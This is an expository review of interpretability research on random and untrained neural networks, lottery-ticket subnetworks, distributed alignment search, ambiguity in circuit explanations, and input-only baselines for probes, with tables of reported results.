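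| Task (accuracy, %) | Unembedding only | Token and positional embeddings only | Token embeddings and unembedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, training pairs | 47.9 | 68.3 | 100.0 |
| Modular addition, test pairs | 0.4 | 1.2 | 100.0 |
| Associative recall | 17.7 | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| Decimal addition | 27.3 | 100.0 | 48.5 |
| Bracket matching | 92.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Training only the unembedding amounts to fitting a linear probe on an untrained transformer, as in reservoir computing. On modular addition, the probe learned almost half of the training pairs but did no better than chance on new ones. The random layers produced features distinct enough for the probe to memorize answers, but it could not learn the rule from them.

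Training the embeddings changes the input to the random layers. A random table gives 5 and 6 unrelated vectors, so the input doesn't reflect their order. In the table trained on modular addition, Zhong and Andreas found the numbers arranged in circles. If each number is an angle, adding two numbers means adding their angles, and sums that differ by a multiple of the modulus land on the same point. Fully trained models also learn circular embeddings for this task.

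An attention head compares a query vector at one position with key vectors at other positions, and copies information mainly from the positions that match best. In the recall task, a first-layer head attended from each value to its marker, and a second-layer head attended from the final marker to the matching value, although both heads' own weights were random. This pattern resembles an induction head, a mechanism in trained language models that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it.

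### Working in a few dimensions

Zhong and Andreas explain these results by what they call subspace selection. What a random layer computes is useless for most inputs, but a 1,024-dimensional space contains a huge number of smaller subspaces, and the layer behaves differently on each. Training can find embeddings that keep the activations in a subspace where the random layers happen to compute something close to what the task requires. The unembedding then converts the result into an answer.

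To test this, they recorded activations for random inputs and measured the share of the variance that lay along the ten directions with the most variance. They did the same for the ten most variable units. If the variance were spread evenly over 1,024 dimensions, any ten dimensions would account for about 1% of it. The table gives the shares after the last layer. The memorization model had a width of 128, and the language model had a width of 512.

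| Task (share of variance, %) | Top ten directions, random layers | Top ten directions, fully trained | Top ten units, random layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 44.7 | 13.8 | 2.9 |
| Associative recall | 21.5 | 47.7 | 1.6 |
| Decimal addition | 63.5 | 87.3 | 2.8 |
| Bracket matching | 80.9 | 98.2 | 3.7 |
| Memorization | 24.7 | 23.4 | 9.7 |
| Language modelling | 31.7 | 17.6 | 2.9 |

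The random transformer's activations lie mostly in a few directions, and those directions are spread over many units. But on three of the four algorithmic tasks, the fully trained transformer used fewer dimensions. Low-dimensional activations are therefore not unique to random layers, and may largely reflect how few dimensions the tasks require. Zhong and Andreas show that a two-layer transformer needs at most six dimensions for modular addition, and a fixed number for each of the other three tasks.

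Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* Random layers make vectors more alike with depth, so the activations collapse into a few dimensions whether or not this helps with the task. This collapse may well limit deep random transformers, but it doesn't seem to account for all of the concentration here. In the modular addition model, the top ten directions already held 72.9% of the variance in the embeddings, before the first random layer, and their share fell with each layer.

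A better test is to vary how many dimensions the task needs. Zhong and Andreas generated small, random three-layer transformers as targets, then trained only the embeddings of another random transformer to imitate their outputs. This worked for very narrow targets, but the error rose sharply as the targets' width increased from 12 to 16 to 32. Fully trained transformers did much better. This result is the strongest evidence for the subspace explanation, because the explanation correctly predicts when embedding-only training will fail.

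### Memorization and language

Training only the embeddings also worked badly when the task was to memorize arbitrary facts. Zhong and Andreas assigned a random value from 1 to 512 to each of 262,144 pairs of numbers, so each value takes 9 bits to store. A fully trained transformer learned 80.5% of the values, or 2.88 bits per trained parameter, while one with only its embeddings trained learned 4.5%, or 0.41 bits per trained parameter.

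On simple children's stories, a random transformer of width 512 reached a loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 for fully trained models. These losses correspond to the uncertainty of choosing among about 14 and four equally likely tokens, respectively. The random transformer did roughly as well as a fully trained model of width 32, although it had about ten million trained parameters and the smaller model had only 0.7 million. Adding more random layers didn't help.

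The random transformer's stories were largely grammatical and stayed on topic, though they made little sense. Some of that fluency may not depend on the random layers. The residual stream carries each embedding directly to the unembedding, so those two matrices alone can learn which words tend to follow others.

### Selecting weights instead of training them

Another way to get a useful network from random weights is to set some of them to zero and leave the rest unchanged. The list of weights to keep is called a mask.

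In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou, Lan and colleagues first based their masks on an ordinary training run. They noted which weights ended up large without changing sign, then reset those weights to their random starting values and deleted the others. The result classified 80% of handwritten digits correctly, where guessing would give 10%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, it got 24%.

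They next trained the mask directly, which raised accuracy to 95.3% on digits and 65.4% on photographs. Accuracy rose to 98.0% and 76.5% when they also replaced each weight with a constant, keeping only its random sign, and rescaled the weights as the mask changed. Ordinary training of the same networks gave 97.7% and 78.3%.

*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) extended this to ImageNet with an algorithm called edge-popup. It gives every weight a score and uses only the highest-scoring weights in each layer, for example the top 30%. Gradient descent adjusts the scores but never the weights. An unused weight's score rises if using the weight would have reduced the error, so it can be selected later.

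The algorithm selected 20.6 million of the 69 million weights in a Wide ResNet-50, and the resulting subnetwork reached 73.3% accuracy. A fully trained ResNet-34, with 21.8 million weights, reached the same accuracy. The subnetwork's weights were again constants with random signs, and weights drawn from a normal distribution gave only 68.0%. Training all the weights of the Wide ResNet-50 gave 78.1%.

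In these networks, a mask picks out a sparse subnetwork of the random weights. Zhong and Andreas's transformers instead keep every connection, and their trained embeddings rely on directions spread across many units.

### Why good subnetworks exist

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) gave the first proof that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that approximates any given target network, but the random network had to be far larger than the target. Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, showed that a random network is large enough if it is twice as deep as the target and wider by only a logarithmic factor. Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020), in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, independently found a similar improvement.

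Pensia and colleagues' proof approximates each target weight with a sum of random ones. Suppose the target weight is 0.37 and the available numbers are random draws between −1 and 1. On average, about one draw in a hundred falls within 0.01 of the target. But 21 numbers have about two million subsets, so at least one subset will almost certainly have a sum that close. In general, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε numbers if only one can be used, but on the order of log(1/ε) if they can be added together.

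They tried this on a digit classifier with 397,000 trained weights. In 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores, they rebuilt it from subsets of 3,725,871 random numbers, matching its 97.19% accuracy. The search needed the trained network as its target, so all the learning had happened beforehand.

Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, extended the proofs to attention. The difficulty is that pruning a single random matrix can't generally reproduce an arbitrary one. But attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product,

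W_Q W_Kᵀ,

so it is enough to prune two random matrices until their product is close to the target's product. The same trick works for the value and output matrices. The result covers whole transformers as long as they have no normalization layers.

In an experiment with a single attention head, the error shrank roughly as 0.8 × exp(−0.06n), where n is the head's hidden dimension. By that formula, reaching an error of 0.01 requires about 73 dimensions. Otsuka and colleagues also used edge-popup to find subnetworks in GPT-2 models. They found that enlarging the random query and key weights by a factor of about 2.8 gave better subnetworks, whose loss approached that of trained models.

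### What "already present" means

A mask can hold a lot of information even though it contains only zeros and ones. The digit classifier that Zhou and colleagues pruned has about 266,000 weights, so its mask can hold up to 266,000 bits. The correct labels of all 55,000 training images take only about 183,000 bits. The network also works on new images, so the mask doesn't simply store those labels, but it is large enough to hold what the network needs to learn from the data.

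Choosing 30% of the Wide ResNet-50's 69 million weights takes about 61 million bits, or 2.8 bits for each weight of the ResNet-34 that network matched. This is close to the 2.88 bits per parameter that Zhong and Andreas measured in a fully trained transformer. The two figures come from very different networks, but they suggest that a mask can carry about as much information as ordinary training puts into the weights.

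Pensia and colleagues proved a more general version of this point. Pruning a random network with N weights can produce at most 2ᴺ different networks, one for each possible mask. The random network needs at least on the order of d² log(1/ε) weights if pruning is to approximate every linear function of d inputs and d outputs (up to a fixed size) to an accuracy of ε. That is roughly the number of bits needed to write down a d × d matrix to that accuracy, so the mask, which has one bit per weight, must be long enough to describe the target.

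Ramanujan and colleagues' experiments fit this account. Accuracy was best when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, the range with the most possible masks. Choosing a subnetwork of the same size from a wider network improved accuracy. When they kept nearly all the weights, accuracy was poor, although every weight in the successful subnetworks was still there.

The same reasoning applies to trained embeddings. In the decimal addition model, Zhong and Andreas trained 104,448 parameters, or 0.4% of the total, and froze the other 25,194,496. Even at the 0.41 bits per parameter from the memorization test, the trained parameters could store about 43,000 bits, far more than a short computer program for adding two numbers needs. The model was also trained on ten million worked examples.

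The random layers still carry out the computation, and the trained embeddings determine which computation they perform. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far too many for the embeddings to store the answers. A token's embedding also doesn't depend on the other tokens, so only the random layers can combine digits.

Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026) prove in *Fixed Universal Transformers* that, with probability 1, a wide enough random transformer can exactly reproduce any smaller one with the same number of layers and heads, given the right input embedding. The basic theorem covers attention-only transformers. Once the attention patterns match, such a transformer is a sum of matrix products, one for each path through the heads. Matching the target then requires solving linear equations for the embedding, and these are solvable for almost all random weights.

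If a capability counts as already present whenever some embedding produces it, a random transformer of this kind already contains every smaller transformer, including those that add incorrectly. Liu and colleagues compare the embedding to a program and the fixed transformer to a universal computer. In one of their experiments, the embedding has 30 × 1,024 = 30,720 entries, while a target transformer of the size it can reproduce has 20,160 weights, so the embedding has ample room to specify the whole target.

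The theorem requires random transformers to be much wider than ordinary ones. With L layers of H heads, there are Hᴸ paths, and the required width grows in proportion to that number. For 12 layers of 12 heads, as in the smallest GPT-2, Liu and colleagues' formula gives a width of about eight quadrillion, whereas GPT-2's is 768. They also prove that any method that reproduces the target's attention patterns needs a width of at least Hᴸᐟ², or about three million here. The proof extends to residual connections and some kinds of MLP, but not to standard layer normalization.

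The existence of a suitable embedding also doesn't mean that gradient descent will find it. Liu and colleagues tested a task that requires several lookups in a row, such as finding what followed the last "a", then what followed the last occurrence of that letter. On three lookups, an attention-only model with random layers scored 32.6%, compared with 20% for guessing and 99.5% for full training. Adding residual connections and layer normalization, a setting the theorem doesn't cover, raised the random layers' score to 92.6%.

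Information can also enter through a prompt. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that, with probability 1, a one-layer transformer with random weights can reproduce a kernel estimator, which is a similarity-weighted average of known examples. The prompt encodes each example as a specially chosen vector.

### Claims that training builds a circuit

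Zhong and Andreas found attention patterns like those of induction heads in heads whose own weights were never trained. So when a researcher finds an induction head in a trained language model, it takes more evidence to say that training built it by changing that head's weights. It is still reasonable to say that training produced the head, since an untrained model can't do the task.

Dong and colleagues tested this more directly by freezing different parts of a transformer and training everything else. In one version, the query and key weights stayed random. In another, called MixiT, each layer used a fixed random pattern to mix information between positions, whatever the input was.

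| Task | Fully trained | Random query and key weights | Fixed random mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associative recall, accuracy (%) | 100 | 97.0 | 11.2 |
| Several lookups in a row, accuracy (%) | 99.99 | 96.7 | 48.6 |
| Decimal addition, accuracy (%) | 98.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Wikipedia text, loss | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |

Induction heads formed even with random query and key weights. These fixed weights acted on vectors from trained embeddings and trained earlier layers, so the attention pattern could still depend on the input in useful ways. With fixed mixing, the pattern couldn't depend on the input, and recall failed. Decimal addition, however, didn't need input-dependent attention, so an attention pattern that looks meaningful in a trained addition model may not be necessary for the task.

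Freezing experiments show which weights don't have to change for a model to learn a task. Ordinary training may still change those weights, and the fully trained model may produce the same behaviour in a different way. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether it does, but their recall models suggest that it can. After the first layer, the top ten directions held 83.5% of the variance in the fully trained transformer and 30.0% in the one with random layers.

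Trained layers can also be more useful than random ones on tasks they weren't trained for. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compared six frozen layers from a trained Gemma model with six frozen random layers of the same width. On copying and addition, the model with random layers learned to some extent, but its loss levelled off higher than with the trained layers. On a task apparently based on Rule 90, in which each cell's next state depends on whether its two neighbours differ, the loss with random layers stayed at the level of random guessing for 50,000 steps. The comparison used only two random initializations. Zhong and Andreas's two-layer random transformers did learn to add, so depth or the training set-up may explain part of the difference.

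## Circuits and algorithms found in untrained networks

Zhong and Andreas left open whether fully trained transformers solve tasks in the same way as those with random layers. Answering this would require a test of which algorithm a network runs. Distributed alignment search is a leading candidate, but it can give a perfect score to an untrained language model, depending on how much freedom the researcher gives the search.

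### Testing a network for an algorithm

The test builds on causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's internal states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing a state affects the output in the same way as changing the matching variable. A probe can find information about a variable in a layer even if later layers don't use it. Changing the state and observing the output should show whether they do.

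Atticus Geiger and colleagues devised distributed alignment search to find such translations by gradient descent. One of their test cases is the hierarchical equality task. The input consists of four vectors, x₁ to x₄, with four numbers each, and the correct answer is

(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄),

which is true if both pairs match or neither does. The search has five steps.

1. Choose an algorithm. A natural one computes L (whether x₁ equals x₂) and R (whether x₃ equals x₄), then checks whether L equals R.
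2. Choose a layer of the network, and decide how many coordinates will stand for L and how many for R.
3. Set up an alignment map φ, an invertible function that turns the layer's activations h into an equally long list of new coordinates, φ(h).
4. Run the network on a base input and a source input. Replace the base input's coordinates for L with those of the source input, convert the result back into activations with φ⁻¹, and let the remaining layers finish.
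5. Adjust φ so that the network's output is more likely to match the algorithm's answer, leaving the network's own weights alone. Repeat with many other pairs of inputs.

Suppose both pairs match in the base input, so the correct output is "true", while x₁ and x₂ differ in the source input. After the swap, L is false and R is true, so the algorithm outputs "false", and the network should too. The interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on new inputs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

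In the original method, φ is linear and multiplies the activations by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects them. The activations after a swap are then

h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base),

where P projects onto the directions that stand for L. A linear map therefore only chooses which part of the source state to copy. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this restriction, however, and Sutter and colleagues investigated what happens without it. They compared linear maps with reversible neural networks of up to ten layers, which can bend and stretch the activations in complicated ways.

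### High scores without training

In a small network trained on hierarchical equality, with three layers of 16 units, linear maps gave a much lower IIA in the third layer than in the earlier ones, while non-linear maps gave a nearly perfect IIA in every layer. The linear result alone might suggest that the network works out L and R early and no longer keeps them separate by the third layer, but the non-linear result removes that evidence. On a randomly initialized copy, the best run with the most complex map reached an IIA of more than 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

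Sutter and colleagues then studied language models on indirect object identification. A sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm records in one internal variable whether the giver is the first or second person introduced, then outputs the other person's name. Swapping this variable's value should therefore change which name the model predicts.

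With non-linear maps at the middle layer, this algorithm aligned perfectly with untrained Pythia models of all four sizes tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models can't do the task even after full training. Their trained versions aligned slightly less well than their untrained ones, possibly because late training had concentrated the activations in a few directions and made information harder for the map to extract.

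Finding these alignments took a lot of training. Each map trained for two passes through a million swaps, and for the smallest untrained model the error stayed flat for thousands of steps before suddenly dropping. In a repeat with five random seeds of the 410-million-parameter model, the search found no good alignment for one seed, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to poor training of the map.

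With simpler maps, alignment depended on training. An eight-layer map aligned almost perfectly at every checkpoint of the 410-million-parameter model, including initialization, even though the model began to learn the task only at around step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect alignment only as training progressed. The alignment of linear maps roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. Training had evidently made the relevant information much easier to manipulate, which a researcher using only the eight-layer map would have missed.

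Linear maps can also tell algorithms apart when the right answer is known. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues used a logical task with two equivalent solutions,

(a and b) or (b and c) = b and (a or c),

where a, b and c each state whether two vectors are equal. They trained one network to compute "a and b" and "b and c" as intermediate steps, and another to compute b and "a or c". With linear maps at the layer where they had built in these steps, each network aligned perfectly with its own algorithm, while the other algorithm scored only about 0.75 on the first network and 0.65 on the second. With non-linear maps, both algorithms aligned almost perfectly with both networks.

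These results support using linear maps, but a good score from a linear map should still be compared with a random baseline. Sutter and colleagues note that earlier studies sometimes found above-chance alignment in random models too. A linear map also has many free parameters. Choosing 512 of the 1,024 dimensions in the 410-million-parameter model, as they did, involves about 262,000.

### How the alignment map can do the work

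Sutter and colleagues proved that, with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions. (The swaps may only use states that some input, or some earlier swap, can produce, as is usual in practice.)

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations. Transformers almost certainly satisfy this at initialization, if one ignores rounding.
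- At every layer, each possible answer has at least one setting of the activations that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to give every variable in the algorithm its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs a map that runs the algorithm itself. Since the inputs are countable, so are the activations they produce, and a single real number can identify any one of them. The map can therefore make each new coordinate a complete record of the input. When a swap combines coordinates from two inputs, the result is usually a list that no single input would produce, so φ⁻¹ can convert it into any unused activations. It identifies the inputs that were mixed, computes the algorithm's answer for them, and returns activations that the network's remaining layers turn into that answer.

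A practical map is far less powerful than this, but step 5 of the search tends to have a similar effect. Gradient descent trains φ only to produce the algorithm's answer, regardless of whether the network or the map does the computation.

The definition of causal abstraction requires the network and the algorithm to agree without interventions as well as with them, but IIA counts only swaps. Without a swap, φ and φ⁻¹ cancel out and the network gives its usual answer, so the theorem applies only if the network solves the task. The untrained models don't solve it, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and a perfect IIA doesn't make the algorithm a causal abstraction of them in the strict sense.

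A simple check is therefore to compare IIA with the network's ordinary accuracy. If a model chooses the right name half the time on its own but follows the algorithm perfectly after every swap, much of that ability must come from the map. Sutter and colleagues found that even linear maps sometimes gave an IIA higher than the model's accuracy, and they acknowledge that these maps may also be learning the task.

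### Testing the map on new names

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that gradient descent will find it or that it will work on new inputs. For hierarchical equality, Sutter and colleagues also tested an algorithm whose only internal variable is a copy of x₁. Its IIA stayed at around 50% even with non-linear maps. A map trained on 1,000 swaps fit them with more than 99% accuracy, but with the full 1.28 million, accuracy stayed below 55% even on the training swaps. No two of 1.28 million sampled inputs produced the same activations, so the network had kept the necessary information, and the map probably lacked the capacity to use it.

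The maps that scored perfectly on untrained language models were tested on new sentences, so they had not simply memorized their training sentences. But the training and test sentences used the same names. When Sutter and colleagues tested with different names, even complex maps failed to align the algorithm with the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still aligned perfectly, and the linear map did reasonably well.

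The map for the untrained model had probably learned which activations make that particular random network score each name higher. This would work for any sentence containing those names, but not for a new name, because the map would not have learned which activations to use for it. A trained model already has a general way of copying a name from earlier in the sentence, so the map only needs to redirect it.

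This test is the study's best evidence that non-linear maps can distinguish a trained model from an untrained one. It resembles testing a part-of-speech probe on words it has never seen. But the paper reports it for only one task and one model size, and passing it wouldn't show that the trained model uses the proposed algorithm and no other.

Sutter and colleagues compare the choice of map to the older dispute over how complex a probe should be, but don't claim to resolve it. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to think the network encodes the relevant variables linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. They think generalization to new inputs should play a larger role, and the experiment with new names supports this view.

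### Counting the explanations of a small network

Researchers can also find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. They call a circuit faithful if it passes the usual test, in which they disable everything else in the network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether more than one explanation can pass such tests, using networks small enough to check essentially every candidate.

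Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true, and found 85 different circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron consistently with its activations. They found an average of 536 assignments per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also tested two candidate algorithms by swapping states. Both achieved a perfect IIA, with 159 different ways of matching the algorithms' variables to neurons.

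The printed results for another XOR network help explain why there are so many interpretations. One hidden neuron's activation is lowest when both inputs are true, highest when both are false, and intermediate otherwise. The neuron computes NAND (not both) if the researcher counts every level above the lowest as "true", and NOR (neither) if only the highest level counts. Both readings fit the activations, but they lead to different explanations of the later layers.

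Some of the other interpretations are less of a problem because they differ only in cases that never arise. In one pair, both interpretations have the output neuron negate one of its inputs, but one also requires the other input to be true. These two gates disagree only when both of the neuron's inputs are false, which no input to the network causes. The total therefore overstates the number of meaningfully different explanations, but the ambiguity between NAND and NOR remains.

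Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches between algorithms and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off at about four gates.

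Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't enumerate all of its circuits, but they found 3,209 valid ones in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, it can combine with each of these, so a larger network can still have many valid circuits. However, the last layers were only three neurons wide, far narrower than those of a language model.

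Whether it matters that a network has several explanations depends on what the explanations are for. Méloux and colleagues point out that they can all be useful for predicting or controlling the network. But a researcher who finds one faithful circuit can't call it *the* mechanism without ruling out the others, and in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

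### Two pathways that each suffice

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has a minimal example of why faithfulness can't always choose between circuits. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B.

The network always outputs X. If a researcher disables either A or B by setting it to 0, the output is still X because the other carries the signal. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} are therefore all perfectly faithful. Preferring smaller circuits eliminates {A, B}, the only one that describes the whole network. This leaves {A} and {B} tied, and no preference that treats A and B alike can break the tie.

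Changing one unit at a time does separate them. The table gives the output when X is 0 and the researcher forces one unit to 1. If a circuit that leaves out a unit is correct, forcing that unit will have no effect.

| System | Nothing forced | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit {A} | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit {B} | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit {A, B} | 0 | 1 | 1 |

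Only {A, B} matches the network in every column. Forcing A to 1 gives it the value it would have if X were 1, which is the same kind of swap that IIA uses. Swaps can therefore rule out explanations that faithfulness can't, even though they left many possibilities in the XOR networks. The units to change are obvious in this example, but in a large model, a backup pathway may become active only for certain inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes finding the right interventions for such cases as an open problem.

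### Random circuits and untrained models

A faithful circuit in a trained model also needs a baseline, because any large enough part of the network might reproduce the model's behaviour. One option is to draw random sets of connections of the same size from the same model and measure their faithfulness. If many of them are as faithful as the proposed circuit, there is little reason to think that its particular connections are special. Claudia Shi and colleagues developed hypothesis tests for circuits in 2024. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls these the closest existing version of the testing it recommends.

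Beating random circuits is a fairly weak result, because it can show that a circuit is unusual but not that it is unique. The XOR networks each have 9,625 possible circuits, counting only those that use both inputs and have no dead-end connections. In one of these networks, Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively and found 59 perfect circuits, or about 0.6% of that number. Any one of the 59 would easily beat a random sample, but 58 others would do equally well.

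Random circuits in a trained model all use trained weights, so they also can't show whether the search would find a circuit in a model that had learned nothing. Testing that requires an untrained network, and there is little evidence of this kind. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists circuit discovery among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of random networks, citing Méloux and colleagues. They report in one sentence, without counts, that they also found multiple explanations in random networks that happened to compute a logic gate.

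Those networks are unusual because each one happens to compute the gate. Finding circuits in them shows that circuits can exist without training, but not that the method finds circuits for behaviour a network lacks. The results from untrained Pythia models don't show this either, because they come from alignment maps trained on the algorithm's outputs. A standard circuit search involves no such training and looks only for a circuit that reproduces what the model already does.

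A standard circuit search on an untrained language model would need a carefully chosen score. Faithfulness is often measured by how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's. An untrained model's predictions are almost uniform and would probably stay that way with most of its connections disabled, so nearly any circuit would look faithful. "Loss recovered" fails on random models for much the same reason. The score would have to measure something that varies with the input, such as how much more probability the model gives one name than another. In an untrained model, these differences are tiny and arbitrary, but a search could still find connections that reproduce them.

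## Separating input statistics from learned computation

A random network shows what a method finds without training, but it is an imperfect measure of what the method could find in the input alone. Random layers can lose some of the input's information and mix in information from neighbouring words. To measure what a layer adds, researchers need baselines that leave out the network, or at least its layers.

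### Predicting the label without the network

The simplest input-only baseline gives each word its most frequent label in the probe's training data. Zhang and Bowman got about 90% accuracy on English parts of speech this way. Other baselines use a token's position, a bag of words (which words a text contains, regardless of order), or n-grams (short runs of characters or words).

Input statistics alone can predict some properties well. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) trained a classifier on counts of words and word pairs, without activations, to detect toxic text and attempts to get around a model's safety rules, and it reached an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.98. A probe with a similar score on these tasks could be picking up distinctive vocabulary.

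In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) computed baselines of this kind for several well-known probes. Published probes predicted a user's age, gender, education and social status from a chat model's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy, but an n-gram classifier on the conversation text reached 92% to 98%. The people in these conversations were fictional, and the text was written to reveal who they were.

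The baseline can also show which version of a claim the evidence supports. Othello-GPT is a transformer that predicts moves in Othello, a board game in which a move can flip the opponent's discs. Garg's baseline uses who placed each disc but ignores all flips, and it correctly labels 80% of squares as black, white or empty. A linear probe for the same labels gets only 74% right. With the labels "mine, theirs or empty", the linear probe gets 99% and the baseline 81%, so this probe is good evidence that the model keeps track of flips.

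Static word vectors such as GloVe, which ignore context, are a stronger baseline. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used them to predict the latitude and longitude of about 6,700 places from their names. The table gives R², the share of the variation that a linear probe explains.

| What the probe reads | Latitude | Longitude |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged over the name | 0.47 | 0.53 |
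| Llama-2-7B's input embeddings, averaged over the name | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Llama-2-7B's best layer | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| The place's true country, and nothing else | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Llama's layers clearly add information. The last row suggests that this is mostly better information about which country a place is in, since guessing the average position of the right country is even more accurate. Within countries, Llama's predictions had a correlation with the true positions of only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude.

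An n-gram classifier is trained only on its labelled examples, but GloVe was trained on billions of words, and Llama's embeddings are part of the trained model. Comparing a layer with the model's own embeddings therefore measures what the layers add, not everything the model has learned, because some of that is in the embeddings.

### Why subtracting accuracies can mislead

In an invented example, a probe predicts parts of speech. Always guessing the most common tag gives 15% accuracy, and assigning each word its most frequent tag gives 88%. The probe reaches 87% on a random network and 96% on the trained one. The trained network's gain is 81 points over always guessing the most common tag, but only eight over the per-word baseline and nine over the random network.

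Eight points is a lot this close to the ceiling. The error rate falls from 12% to 4%, so the trained network gets rid of two-thirds of the baseline's errors. A rise from 60% to 68% is also eight points, but removes only a fifth of the errors. Garg therefore divides the gain by the available headroom:

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the best score possible from the simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best score possible from everything the network receives. In the invented example, the ratio is 8/12, or 67%, if the ceiling is 100%. If labeling errors lower the ceiling to 98%, the ratio is 8/10, or 80%. The ratio is unreliable when the floor and ceiling are close together, because a small error in either can change it a lot.

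Garg tested the formula on small transformers that estimate an effect from several noisy studies without being given how much the studies truly differ. The probe predicted the studies' total precision, which depends on that hidden difference. When the studies became noisier, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the headroom before the change and 82% after it, so R² fell because the data had become less informative, while the network still extracted about the same share of the available information.

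Subtracting a random network's score causes a different problem if the random layers lose information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* probed a small Pythia model for the coordinates of places. R² was about 0.45 at the trained embeddings and about 0.38 after those embeddings passed through random layers. Trained layers could therefore score about 0.07 higher than random ones just by preserving the information already in the embeddings.

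The loss can also hide a contribution from the random layers. In the invented example, the random network scores one point below the per-word baseline, but it may still correctly tag some words that the baseline gets wrong. Suppose 88 of 100 test words have their usual tag and 12 have an unusual one.

| Correct answers (invented) | Usual tag (88 words) | Unusual tag (12 words) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
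| Most frequent tag per word | 88 | 0 | 88 |
| Random network | 82 | 5 | 87 |
| Trained network | 87 | 9 | 96 |

The random layers blur the identity of some words, which loses six correct answers, but they also mix in information from neighbouring words, which gains five. A probe that was also given the word's identity, and always used whichever source was right, would get 93 correct with the random network and 97 with the trained one. Training would then account for four extra correct answers, not nine.

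### Conditional probing

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, turn this idea into a method. They train one probe on the baseline and the layer together and another on the baseline alone, then subtract:

Perf([B; φ]) − Perf([B; 0]).

B is the baseline, such as the word's embedding, and φ is the layer's activations. The brackets join two vectors end to end, and the zeros take the place of φ. Both probes receive B, so the layer's score doesn't rise if φ repeats information in B or fall if φ has lost it.

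If performance is measured by prediction loss in bits, the difference estimates the usable information in the layer beyond the baseline. Let V be the set of probes the researcher allows, such as all linear ones, and let H_V(Y | R) be the lowest expected loss that any of them can achieve when predicting the label Y from R. The usable information is then

I_V(φ → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ).

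Because of the restriction to V, a layer can increase usable information, much as decrypting a document makes its topic available to a linear probe. Without that restriction, usable information would be ordinary mutual information, which no layer can increase.

Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to RoBERTa with linear probes for 17 parts of speech. The table shows the loss in bits and the gains calculated from it.

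| RoBERTa layer | Loss, layer alone | Loss, layer and embedding | Plain gain | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.336 | 0.335 | – | – |
| 4 | 0.117 | 0.109 | 0.219 | 0.226 |
| 8 | 0.129 | 0.108 | 0.207 | 0.227 |
| 12 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.175 | 0.219 |

The gain shrank by a fifth between layers 4 and 12 on the plain measure, but by only 3% on the conditional measure. The upper layers mostly lost information that the word alone reveals, and kept nearly all the information that the lower layers had computed from context. Conditioning on the embedding made little difference to the pattern across layers for named entities and sentiment.

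Layers differ considerably in how well they preserve the identity of the current token. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes to identify that token at each depth. The probes performed very well in the earliest layers and worst around the middle of the network, then partly recovered before declining again near the end. A direct comparison of layers will mix these changes with any change in the property of interest.

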